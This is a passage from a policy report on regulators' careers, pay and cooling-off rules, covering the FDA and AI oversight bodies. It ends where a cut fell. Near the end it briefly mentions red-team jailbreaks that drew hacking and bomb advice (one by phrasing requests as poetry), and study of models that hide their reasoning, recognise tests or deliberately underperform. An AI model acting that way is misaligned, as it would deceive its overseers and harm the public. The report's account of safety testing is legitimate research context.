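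Agency heads with industry careers were also 45% to 60% more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity. Duchin and Wang measured complexity by counting each rule's words, commands such as "shall" and "must", and logical terms such as "if" and "or". A complicated industry may need complicated rules. But a former official who understands those rules can also charge for explaining them, so stricter regulation doesn't necessarily serve the public interest.

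*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), a summary of this research, concludes that the findings challenge the idea that the revolving door makes regulators passive. Kalmenovitz is therefore an author of some of the best recent evidence on both sides.

These results are correlations and could be explained in other ways. A president who wants tough enforcement might choose a former banker because the industry will take her seriously. Some cases also take years, so a new head may get the credit for work that began under the previous head. The 2025 summary counts only people who worked in industry both before and after running an agency, so the comparison can't separate the effect of what they had learned in industry from the effect of what they hoped to gain by returning.

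By contrast, Wirsching's 2018 study of central bank governors found that those who had come from finance were more inclined to loosen financial regulation than those who hadn't. The two results may be compatible, because central bank governors influence the rules for a whole industry, while much of an agency head's work is punishing firms that break them. A former banker could believe that banks have too many rules and still punish a bank severely for breaking them.

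### Why the results differ

Eckstein and colleagues argue that the revolving door varies too much between agencies, ranks and destinations to be called good or bad in general. They found that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest American public companies had worked in the public sector. Only 128 of those were at companies in the sector that their agency had dealt with. It's hard to see how the rest could have been lenient towards their future employer while in government.

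The average time between the government job and the current company job was 2.8 years for former members and staff of Congress, compared with 11.4 years for people from the SEC. The longer gap for the SEC is only weak evidence that companies weren't rewarding favours, because a former SEC lawyer may have spent most of those years at a law firm, which Eckstein and colleagues' data don't cover.

The nature of the work probably matters most. A patent examiner deals with one applicant at a time, and the applicant is often the only one who notices her leniency. An SEC lawyer is more likely to join a law firm than the company she is suing, and law firms want formidable lawyers and get more business when the SEC is strict. Any employer can look up an agency head's public record. These cases suggest that leniency improves a regulator's job prospects when the future employer benefits from it directly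 and few others are watching, while strictness helps when many employers can see the results. This is an inference from a handful of studies, and other research that followed drug reviewers' careers offers a further check on it.

AI evaluators resemble both the patent examiners and the SEC lawyers. Like the examiners, they deal directly with companies that might hire them, and there are very few such companies. If five labs might hire an evaluator and she offends one, she loses a fifth of her options. Much of her work may also be confidential, in which case the lab she is testing sees more of it than anyone else outside government.

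Like the SEC lawyers, however, evaluators have a skill that employers want, and an evaluator who misses a dangerous capability looks less skilled. One who hopes to work at a lab could therefore look hard for flaws to impress it, but describe them gently to please it. If so, the hope of a lab job would do little harm to the testing itself, and the greater danger would be in how officials word their conclusions and what they recommend.

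### What cooling-off rules do

Governments mostly try to control these incentives with cooling-off rules, but Bond and Glode's model suggests that such rules also make regulators more expensive to hire. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their own model to estimate the effects on recruitment and leniency. In the July draft, they estimate that abolishing the American rule would raise recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 1.3%. In the October draft, they estimate increases of 0.2% and 1.7%, and predict that a two-year ban would reduce recruitment by 0.13% and leniency by 0.5%. The effects are small partly because officials can avoid the rule by staying below the salary threshold. Under a two-year ban, they would give up almost twice as much pay to do so.

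These estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that only leniency raises an official's private pay, which rules out the skill-display hypothesis. It also counts recruits but doesn't account for their quality. A rule that deterred only one in a thousand applicants to an oversight body would still do a lot of damage if that person were the best evaluator in the country.

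Closer supervision looks far more effective in the same model. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that doubling the chance of catching lenient officials would halve leniency and lead to 4.1% fewer recruits. But the halving follows almost automatically from the model's assumption that the expected penalty rises with the square of leniency, so an official whose penalty doubles will choose to be about half as lenient. The model also gives little indication of how a real agency could double its chance of catching lenient officials, which would be hard in AI, where few people can check an evaluator's work.

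Studies of actual rules give a mixed picture. Kalmenovitz and colleagues summarise three of them:

- Law and Long (2012) studied the state commissioners who regulate American utilities. Cooling-off rules lowered electricity prices for industrial customers for a while but had no effect on prices for households or other businesses. Commissioners under the rules served shorter terms and had more trouble finding private jobs, which may mean that the rules attracted weaker candidates.
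- Strickland (2020) found that longer cooling-off periods for state legislators didn't significantly reduce the number who became lobbyists.
- Cain and Drutman (2014) found that a one-year ban on some congressional staff did reduce the share of them who became lobbyists. Lobbying firms hired more of the staff whom the ban didn't cover.

The ban applies to congressional staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found that staff kept their pay below that level to avoid the ban, much as federal officials do.

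The clearest evidence that cooling-off rules deter people from public office comes from elections. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025) found in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* that state laws of this kind reduced the number of new candidates, especially independents and moderates. Regulators may respond differently, since elections attract people with unusually strong views. But if the rules had the same effect on AI oversight bodies, they would affect both the number of staff and their views, because a larger share would be people committed enough to apply anyway.

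The American rule restricts contact with a former agency, which is a serious obstacle for a lobbyist but a minor one for an engineer who tests models inside a lab. It would therefore probably deter few AI evaluators from joining the government, and do little to stop those who join from trying to please a future employer. It matters more for the few who would later manage a lab's dealings with government.

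Another American law, which Eckstein and colleagues describe, applies before officials leave. It generally bars them from working on a matter that affects a company with which they are negotiating a job. At an AI oversight body, an evaluator discussing a job with a lab would have to stop testing that lab's models. Because there are so few labs, a small team could soon have nobody free to test the most important model.

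A ban on working for any lab would be much more costly to evaluators. Suppose an oversight body pays 100 a year, a lab pays 300, and Maya plans to spend two years in government before moving. She is already giving up 400, and if she had to wait another year and stayed in her public job, she would give up 600. Someone who never intended to leave would lose nothing. The ban would therefore shift recruitment towards people who want a career in oversight and away from those who want to learn a lot in two years and then leave. The federal pay records give some reason to worry about losing the second group, because the officials who took the most trouble to keep their options open had also earned the most promotions.

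## Career moves and hiring at medicines regulators

The work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is closer to AI oversight than that of the SEC or the banking agencies. FDA reviewers are specialists who judge complicated technical evidence before a product goes on sale, and most of that evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the product. Industry also pays better. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, has said that drug companies can pay its staff twice as much, as Yang notes in *The FDA Revolving Door* (2023).

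A company usually tests a new drug on people in three stages, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with thousands. It then applies to the FDA for approval, paying $2 million in fees. A team of doctors, pharmacologists, statisticians and other specialists aims to finish its review within ten months, or six for an urgent drug. Each reviewer writes a recommendation on her part of the evidence, and supervisors and directors consider all the recommendations. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter", which explains why it can't approve the application as it stands. By one estimate Yang cites, each day of delay costs a company about $1 million, so companies have good reason to hire people who know how reviews work.

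Drug reviewers have far more potential employers than AI evaluators do. Between 2009 and 2019, 452 companies filed applications that the FDA eventually approved, while only a few labs build the most capable AI models. A reviewer who annoys one drug company can still apply to hundreds of others.

### How many people move to industry

In 2016 two doctors, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, published a study of 55 FDA reviewers who had worked on cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 26 left the agency, and 15 of the 26 later worked or consulted for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Those 15 were 27% of all the reviewers and 58% of those who left. The Hospitalist reported that Bien and Prasad couldn't trace everyone's later job, so the true shares may be higher.

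Cancer specialists are probably in unusually high demand. Kaestner and Prasad (2017), in *The availability of jobs in the biopharmaceutical industry is 45-fold greater*, found that medical journals carried about 45 times as many industry job adverts for cancer and blood specialists as for other medical specialists.

Yang used LinkedIn profiles to follow a broader group of 724 reviewers. By May 2021, 142 of them (20%) had joined drug companies that had filed applications with the FDA, and 202 had left for other employers. So about 41% of those who left went to companies that the FDA reviews, compared with Bien and Prasad's 58%. Part of the difference arises because Bien and Prasad also counted consulting. Yang began with 1,738 names but could use fewer than half. If people who want industry jobs are more likely to keep a LinkedIn profile, even 20% may be too high.

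Political appointees leave for industry more often than they come from it. *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation* (Kanter and Carpenter, 2023) studied 766 people appointed between 2004 and 2020 to the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. Of these, 15% worked in industry immediately before their appointment and 32% went to industry afterwards. The appointees were agency heads, senior administrators and their aides, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Study of “Revolving Door” in Washington Shows One-Third of HHS Appointees Leave*, so the figures don't describe the scientists who review drugs. The pattern is stronger among FDA commissioners, all of whom since 2000 have gone on to work for industry, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door*.

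The FDA also takes advice from outside doctors, who vote on whether a drug should be approved. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018) examined payments to 107 of these advisers, who had considered 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Of the 107, 66 (62%) later received money from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. The sums ranged from less than $10,000 to more than $1 million and included consulting fees, travel costs and research funding. A company may simply want to work with the leading experts on a disease, who are also the people the FDA would ask for advice.

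Bien and Prasad, Kanter and Carpenter, and Piller counted only moves or payments, and didn't test whether anyone judged a drug differently because of the job or payment that came later. Prasad told KFF Health News that he wondered whether reviewers who hoped for an industry job would give companies the benefit of the doubt. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy commissioner of the FDA, replied that so many people check each decision that an individual would find it very hard to do something improper without getting caught.

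### Whether future industry employees review drugs differently

Yang tested this by linking the 724 reviewers to 1,121 applications that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2019. Yang compared reviewers who later joined the industry with those who didn't but had handled applications from the same company. The outcomes were whether the FDA approved the drug without first rejecting it, how long the review took, and how many adverse events (suspected side effects and other problems) people reported once the drug was on sale.

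Reviewers who later joined industry were no more likely than others to be on teams that approved a drug at the first attempt. Their reviews took about 3% (roughly 15 days) longer, and the drugs they reviewed later had more reports of adverse events. The extra time came from junior reviewers and the extra adverse events from senior ones. Yang concludes that juniors were showing their skill, while seniors, who have more say over decisions and less time, were being lenient.

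The evidence for leniency is weaker than it looks. A drug can have many adverse events because many people take it or because it is a harsh treatment for a deadly disease. Yang controls for the number of older Americans who received each drug through Medicare and for any special status the FDA gave it, but doesn't mention controlling for the disease it treats. If companies are keenest to hire senior cancer specialists, and cancer drugs have more side effects, the same pattern would appear without any leniency. The outcomes also reflect the decisions of whole teams, typically of six reviewers, and Yang can't observe what any one reviewer argued for.

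Another of Yang's tests addresses part of this problem by comparing different applications handled by the same reviewer. People tend to look for work in places they know, so Yang assumed that reviewers who later joined the industry would most want to impress companies near the college where they first studied. These reviewers spent longer on applications from nearby companies, and those drugs had more adverse events. Reviewers who never joined the industry showed no such pattern, which makes loyalty to a home region an unlikely explanation. But companies in the same region may develop similar kinds of drugs.

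Few reviewers in the data joined a company whose drug they had reviewed. The data contain 7,352 pairs of a reviewer and an application, and in about 1,400 of them the reviewer later worked in industry. The reviewer joined the company that had applied in only 32 pairs. By contrast, Gizmodo quoted Piller as saying that FDA employees commonly move to lucrative jobs for companies they recently regulated. Yang suggests that reviewers may avoid such moves because of conflict-of-interest rules, or that the sample may miss some of the moves.

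Yang's comparison of leavers and stayers is the most direct evidence on self-selection. Reviewers who joined the industry did not differ significantly from the others in seniority, length of service, sex, highest degree or whether they had been to college in the United States. By contrast, among the bank regulators Lucca and colleagues studied, people with advanced degrees left sooner. Degrees are only a rough guide to skill, and none of Yang's measures captures how worried a reviewer is about unsafe drugs.

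The companies seem to have gained expertise. Those that employed more experienced former junior reviewers later produced drugs with fewer adverse events. Experience among former senior reviewers was associated with more approvals at the first attempt, but not with a clear improvement in the drugs. A junior reviewer's move to industry may therefore benefit patients, even though the FDA has to replace her. If AI evaluators are similar, a lab that hires them might build safer models.

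Sharfstein's point about checks applies best to junior staff, whose work several other people read. Karas (2023), in *FDA's Revolving Door*, recommends layers of checks on the discretion of senior officials, the group in which Yang found possible leniency. Such checks would be harder to arrange at a small AI oversight body, where few people can judge an evaluator's work.

### Why reviewers may be cautious whoever they are

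A drug regulator can make two kinds of mistake, and they have very different consequences for the official responsible.

| Mistake | Who is harmed | Who notices | What the official can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a harmful drug | Patients who take it | Patients, doctors and journalists, once reports of side effects build up | Public blame and perhaps a congressional inquiry |
| Delaying or refusing a good drug | Patients who could have taken it | Mainly the company, since most patients never learn which drug would have helped them | Usually little, unless patients organise |

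Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a drug is harmful. Approving a harmful drug would cost the official $A$ in blame, and delaying a good one would cost her $D$. If she wants to keep the expected blame as low as possible, she approves the drug only when

$$p < \frac{D}{A + D}$$

If approving a harmful drug and rejecting a good one are equally bad for a regulator, she approves any drug that is more likely to be good than harmful. If approving a harmful drug is nine times as bad for her, she approves only when the chance of harm is below 10%. Neither her opinion of drug companies nor her personal risk aversion affects her decision.

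Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied appointees with Kanter, argues that FDA officials gain by waiting until they know more, because the agency protects its reputation and approval is hard to take back. Complaints about delay weaken that incentive. In a 2002 article, he found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease received more media attention or had a wealthier patient organisation. In the formula, publicity raises $D$. If it tripled the blame for delay in the example, the same official would accept a 25% chance of harm instead of 10%.

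Some pressures favor approval instead. Drug companies paid for 75% of the FDA's scientific review budgets for branded and generic drugs in 2017, up from 27% in 1993, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* reports that David Graham, who had worked on drug safety at the FDA for almost 20 years, called the agency "an entire institution whose mission is to approve drugs and make industry happy". *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* reports that FDA officials appear to have worked with the maker of an Alzheimer's drug to get it approved because it reduced plaques in the brain, despite what the FDA had told its outside advisers. So the FDA is not cautious about everything, but these pressures too come from the agency's position and would affect almost anyone who worked there.

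Caution is weak evidence of self-selection when the job itself makes nearly everyone cautious. Suppose half of reviewers are strict by temperament and half are lenient, and that 90% of the strict ones and 80% of the lenient ones would delay a borderline drug. If a reviewer delays it, the chance that she is strict rises only from 50% to 53%. An approval would be stronger evidence, because it would raise the chance that she is lenient from 50% to 67%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a job pushes nearly everyone towards the same decision.

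Researchers could learn more by comparing reviewers who face the same pressures, especially if they could see rejected applications as well as approved ones. Bien and Prasad couldn't identify who had worked on rejections, because the documents were secret. Yang asked the FDA for applications that it hadn't approved and learned that they were confidential. The agency later disclosed some of its rejection letters, but it appeared to have paused the disclosures by November 2026 (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

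An AI regulator may face less of this asymmetry between blame for harmful approvals and blame for delays. A lab whose model was delayed would complain to ministers at once, and customers would know what they were waiting for. The harm from a released model might also be hard to trace to one official's decision. Officials at the European AI Office could therefore feel more pressure to let products through than drug reviewers do. If they were strict anyway, their strictness would be stronger evidence about the kind of people the office had attracted than the same strictness would be at the FDA.

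### Paying more to recruit and keep scientists

The FDA has struggled for years to keep its specialists. In 2007, an internal group found that turnover in key scientific areas was twice as high as at other government agencies, according to *FDA Workforce* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. In 2018, the FDA reported that salaries in ten essential occupations were at least 20% below the private-sector average.

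Congress had responded in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which lets the FDA pay scientific and technical staff who work on medical products up to $400,000. In 2021, the Act raised maximum pay for non-executives in Washington from $172,500 to about $235,600. The FDA can also approach candidates directly instead of advertising the job and ranking all applicants.

The Act also changed whom the FDA could hire. Under the ordinary federal rules, a pharmacologist needed a certain number of course credits in chemistry, which ruled out some people with excellent research doctorates. The FDA can now write its own job descriptions for these posts. Without such freedom, an AI oversight body might turn away a gifted engineer who had left university early, and the resulting skill gap would look like an effect of low pay or self-selection even though credential rules had caused it.

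By October 2021, 1,150 people were on the new pay system, about 6% of the workforce. An earlier FDA analysis found that most of those on it had already worked at the agency, so the Act probably influenced who stayed more than who applied. The system was also more selective than the SEC's pay rise, which covered all its lawyers, because the FDA had to show that each person was "outstanding", using performance scores for existing staff. If managers can identify the most competent people, a rule like that could help an agency keep them without also paying more to staff who would have stayed anyway.

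Retention improved after 2018, but GAO found that the FDA could not tell how much of this was due to the Act. Officials acknowledged that an uncertain economy and remote working during the pandemic might also have encouraged people to stay. The FDA had not assigned the higher pay at random, as Dal Bó and colleagues did in Mexico, or tracked simpler things such as where successful applicants came from.

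Even the new salaries were below market rates. The midpoint for one kind of supervising lawyer was 10% less than the private-sector median, and the gap was wider in more senior posts. People who took these jobs presumably valued something besides pay. Professional organisations told GAO that the FDA's mission to protect public health attracted their members. In its recruitment adverts, the agency offered a chance to "make a difference", an appeal much like that of the community posters in Zambia.

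Paying some staff more caused tension within the FDA. Its centre for vaccines and other biological products made limited use of the Act because its budget was small, while the larger drug centre used it as much as it could. Consultants found that such differences contributed to a perception that centres were poaching each other's staff, as Government Executive (2022) reported. A government that paid AI evaluators far more than its other technical staff could similarly end up staffing its oversight body with people from its own cybersecurity teams, leaving those teams short.

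Another part of the Act expanded a programme for senior scientists and allowed salaries of up to $400,000. More than three years later, the health department still hadn't used the new authority to hire anyone, according to Mezher (2020), in *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists*.

### The staff losses of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the government announced that it would lay off 3,500 FDA employees, and the heads of the centres for drugs and for biological products also left, according to BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center*. The agency had employed just over 18,000 people a few years earlier, so the layoffs equalled almost a fifth of that workforce. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency was still recovering in November 2026 and had more than 1,000 open jobs.

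Layoffs aren't self-selection, because the employer decides who goes, but they can affect whether the remaining staff choose to stay. Those with the best outside offers can leave most easily, and their departure would lower the agency's average competence. Those most devoted to public health may stay regardless. Measuring either effect at the FDA would require records of who resigned, how well they had performed and where they went, not just counts of departures and vacancies.

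The cuts may also change who applies. A government job used to offer security in return for lower pay. But in 2026 some staff feared that a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs, according to RAPS's medical regulation newsletter, *This Week at FDA*. In December the FDA once again had an acting commissioner, and some analysts expected no permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Cautious people now have less reason to choose the agency, and higher salaries may not make up for that if applicants don't expect the job to last.

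Replacing the lost expertise will take longer than filling the posts. A 2012 study that GAO cites found that new scientific and technical staff at the FDA needed one to three years to become fully effective. A reviewer who starts in December 2026 may therefore not reach that point until the end of 2029.

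## What AI oversight bodies pay, whom they hire and whom they lose

Drug companies can pay the FDA's scientists about twice their government salary. A leading AI lab can pay a sought-after engineer five times what an oversight body offers, or more. Oversight bodies' pay is known quite precisely because governments publish salary ranges in job adverts, but estimates of lab pay are much less certain.

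### Salaries, shares and tax

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was hiring for a team that studies how to test AI models that may recognise a test or hide their reasoning. Its advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, lists pay bands from £65,000 to £145,000. AISI expected most recruits to this team to start on £85,000 to £95,000, and exceptional candidates on up to £115,000. Only senior leaders at the institute can earn more than £145,000, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026).

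The American centre, CAISSI (then called CAISI), advertised similar work in February 2026. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) offered between $121,785 and $197,200 for a job looking for security weaknesses in AI systems. Two months earlier, NIST (2025) had advertised for an AI research scientist at almost the same pay.

The European AI Office seems to pay less than top AI companies. Its job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000 in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The same article says that technical staff at these companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few get hundreds of millions of dollars.

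| Employer and job | Date | Yearly pay | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, research engineer or scientist | June 2026 | £85,000–95,000 expected (about $114,000–128,000); top band £145,000 (about $195,000) | Salary only, with ordinary UK tax; employer's pension contribution is extra | AI Security Institute |
| European AI Office, various posts | Autumn 2025 | $55,000–120,000 | Salary only, with very little tax | Transformer |
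| CAISSI, research engineer or scientist | February 2026 | $121,785–197,200 | Salary only, with ordinary US tax | NIST |
| Leading labs, technical staff | Autumn 2025 | $1 million or more for those in demand | Whole package, usually including shares; ordinary tax | Transformer |

The lab figure is the least reliable in the table. It comes from a journalist's general statement about what people at the top companies can earn, and many AISI applicants would get lower offers from those companies.

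It also doesn't separate salary from shares. Suppose a $1 million package consists of $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares (an invented split). AISI's top salary would be about half of the lab's salary but only a fifth of the package. An engineer who dislikes uncertain pay would value the shares less, so she would see a smaller gap between AISI's pay and the lab's than a colleague who expected the shares to rise sharply.

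A rule that made recruits sell their lab shares could deter the people who know most about how labs work, because long-serving lab employees often hold a lot of shares. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. He said that he had a mortgage and that the decision was "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, the New York Times reported in May 2026. At those valuations, $1,000 of shares could have grown to up to $225,000, or less if the company issued new shares in between.

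Low tax narrows the pay gap for officials in Brussels, but not by much. An EU specialist earning $120,000 and taxed at 15% would take home $102,000. Someone taxed at 35% would need a salary of about $157,000 to take home the same amount. Both rates are hypothetical, but no plausible rate would make $120,000 competitive with a seven-figure package.

A new member of AISI's testing team who had turned down $1 million would give up almost $900,000 a year. SEC lawyers earned about $300,000 less than lawyers at large firms in 2023. It isn't clear how many people at AISI had an offer as large as $1 million. The New York Times reports that "many" of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages but doesn't give a number. To measure how strongly pay affects which applicants join, a researcher would need to know the best alternative offer each recruit had, and the offers held by those who turned AISI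 down.

Some of the staff called their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expected to leave. A large pay cut is easier to afford for a short stay. Two years at AISI would cost the engineer in the example about $1.8 million, and a whole career many times that. The pay gap may therefore favor people who plan to return to industry.

### AISI's exceptions to civil service rules

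The AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its technical salaries into base pay and a "technical talent allowance". According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the allowance is a civil service term for part of employees' pay, which they can spend however they like. On a salary of £85,000, the base is £44,195 and the allowance is £40,805, so an engineer would earn about half as much without the allowance. The two highest bands have the same base of £71,525 and differ only in the allowance.

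AISI splits salaries into base pay and an allowance. It contributes 28.97% of base pay to the pension and nothing on the allowance. For someone on £85,000, that comes to about £12,800, or 15% of total salary. A cautious engineer who wanted a government job for its pension would get roughly half of what the advertised rate would provide on the full salary.

AISI also needed permission to hire quickly. The British civil service normally has to recruit through fair and open competition, but the law allows exceptions when the service needs them. In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this recruitment, that the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The government added that the team's work was urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government had the right skills. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet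 a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, "Class Approvals".

Under a Class Approval, AISI could hire a small number of people without open competition if they filled an agreed type of role and went through technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on its use of these exceptions, and the Commission then raised the number it allowed. The Commission publishes the exceptions for senior posts and has since used the same approach with other organisations.

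This system probably helps AISI hire people whom a slower process would lose, but it could also make the staff more alike. If managers fill posts by approaching people they know, they will tend to find recruits who have worked in the same places and perhaps hold similar opinions about AI. The Civil Service Commission doesn't give the share of AISI's staff who joined this way. AISI also recruits through public adverts. The process described in the June 2026 advert had up to six stages, including a technical assessment and a research interview, so few people could complete it in a week.

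### Nationality, vetting, place and contract

Nationality rules may exclude an engineer who would accept the lower salary. They restrict engineers least at AISI, which can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, though its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

Security vetting partly undoes this openness. AISI strongly prefers recruits who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. The highest level of clearance usually requires ten. An engineer from San Francisco could get a visa but still be barred from some of the work. Because several of the leading labs are in California, vetting could exclude an unusually large share of the people with lab experience. Even so, an American, Xander Davies, leads AISI's team for attacking models' safeguards.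 He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

The European AI Office can hire only EU citizens. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 posts in 2027, all in the office's enforcement team in Brussels. The posts are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so well under 40 of the new staff will be able to test a model. Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another.

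Being based in Brussels also narrows the pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe's most sought-after AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay, or settle in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. The American centre offered its December 2025 post in either Washington or San Francisco. An office near the labs makes it easier to recruit experienced people without asking their families to move, but also easier for a lab to hire them back.

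The EU posts come with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to up to six years in total. The 40 posts themselves depend on future budgets, and the Commission may cancel or postpone them. These terms are unlikely to attract people who want job security. They may suit people who care strongly about AI regulation, and those who want a year or two of experience to help them get hired elsewhere.

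A six-year limit also gives officials who would like to stay some reason to keep on good terms with potential employers, because they know they will need another job. By the logic of Gailmard and Patty's model, the limit could also discourage staff from mastering enforcement procedures that they wouldn't need at a lab.

### Slow hiring

Applicants to the EU office have to fill in a form about the job and register separately in a central recruitment database. When a post becomes vacant, officials search for the best matches. These candidates may then sit multiple-choice tests, attend an interview, or both, but passing doesn't guarantee an offer.

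Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that hiring at the office took several months in 2025 and that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Transformer reported that political pressure to balance the nationalities of the staff added to the delay. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, thought this was an unspoken preference rather than a formal quota. At the time, the office had no head for its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed the previous December.

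Slow hiring can lower the quality of the applicant pool even if nobody at the office prefers weaker candidates. Suppose half of the applicants are excellent and half are ordinary. Each month, 20% of the excellent applicants still waiting accept other jobs, compared with 5% of the ordinary ones. After five months, 33% of the excellent applicants and 77% of the ordinary ones remain, so excellent applicants make up 30% of the pool. These numbers are invented, but the effect will appear whenever better candidates get other offers sooner. Higher pay would reduce it only if it persuaded candidates to wait.

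NIST cited "a severe shortage of candidates" when it advertised for an agent security team at the American centre under a "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency skip the normal ranking of applicants. The centre also works with experts outside its permanent staff. In December 2025 it invited people to take part as guest researchers or through nonprofit organisations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

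### Staff numbers and budgets

AISI said it had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The New York Times put the total at roughly 100 in May 2026. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff, which would make the two figures consistent, but it doesn't say so.

The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later put the total at more than 140 in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. The office had apparently missed its hiring target, although that figure is too vague to show by how much. Over 40 of the staff were in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Axel Voss, another member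 of the parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

A background in cybersecurity is useful for investigating whether a model can help hackers, but less obviously useful for judging whether a model recognizes that officials are testing it. People who can judge the latter are the hardest to find, and neither the EU figures nor AISI's show how many of the technical staff can do it.

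CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, ABC News reported. Even if the centre spent nothing on computers, offices or benefits, that would pay for about 60 people at the midpoint of the salary range in its February 2026 advert. The top salary in that advert was slightly higher than AISI's, so individual pay can't explain why the British institute is so much larger. A government that wants more evaluators may need to fund more posts before it raises salaries, as Bond and Glode's model also suggests.

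The EU office has less money than AISI and pays less per person. It had a budget of €46.5 million ($55 million), while AISI began with £100 million ($135 million), according to figures Transformer cites from the think tank Center for Future Generations. AISI may have grown faster because of its money, its quicker hiring, its openness to foreigners or its reputation. The two bodies differ in all four, so comparing them can't show how much each one matters.

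### Well-known recruits and average skill

Both bodies have attracted people with impressive careers. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist until 2026, came from Google DeepMind. AISI's technical staff also include former Anthropic and OpenAI employees. The EU safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller joined from Google.

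These appointments show that some highly skilled people will work for a regulator, but they reveal little about average skill. If ten of AISI's 90 technical staff had turned down jobs at the best labs, the average would still depend mainly on the other 80. Journalists and recruiters also have good reasons to mention a former DeepMind researcher and leave out a colleague who had no other offer.

In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) wrote that he joined because progress on technical safety was too slow, AI developers and society needed better coordination, and governments had a large part to play in it. He also described AISI as the first organisation he had known that was "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". That fits the idea that people who worry about AI choose oversight, but it is one man's impression, and he was choosing his colleagues for part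 of his time there.

He had also expected to give up technical research when he left DeepMind to advise policymakers, because he thought researchers at a lab had better access to the most advanced models. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". If other lab researchers believe that serious research only happens at labs, they won't apply to an oversight body even for a much higher salary. AISI appears to understand this. On its careers page, it promises access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and freedom to pursue research without pressure to build a product.

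### Judging competence by results

The staff's work is a better measure of their competence. The New York Times reported that AISI has found serious safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. When the team reports a weakness, the company tries to fix it and replies, so the people who know the model best evidently take the findings seriously.

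AISI can also work fast. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Around the same time, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

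This is good evidence that AISI has capable people, but it doesn't show how they compare with a lab's staff. Breaking a model's safeguards may not require exceptional skill, since academics in Italy got bomb-related instructions from a model by writing their requests as poetry. AISI also keeps much of its research private, and nobody outside can count the dangers it looked for and missed.

Software and test methods that other people can use are easier to check, because an outside engineer can run them and judge whether they work. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published parts of its evaluation software, along with a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. But counting publications would favour an organisation with a large budget and freedom to publish over one whose equally skilled staff write confidential reports.

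A fair comparison would give several teams the same time, the same computing power and the same models, in which the organisers had hidden faults. The organisers could then count the faults each team found and its false reports. AISI's recent work includes "auditing games" of roughly this kind, about models that deliberately do badly on tests. If officials and lab employees both took part, such a game could measure the gap in competence, for which salaries and former employers are only indirect evidence. It would need to include typical members of staff, because each side's best people, like well-known recruits, don't show how competent the rest are.

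### Where people go when they leave

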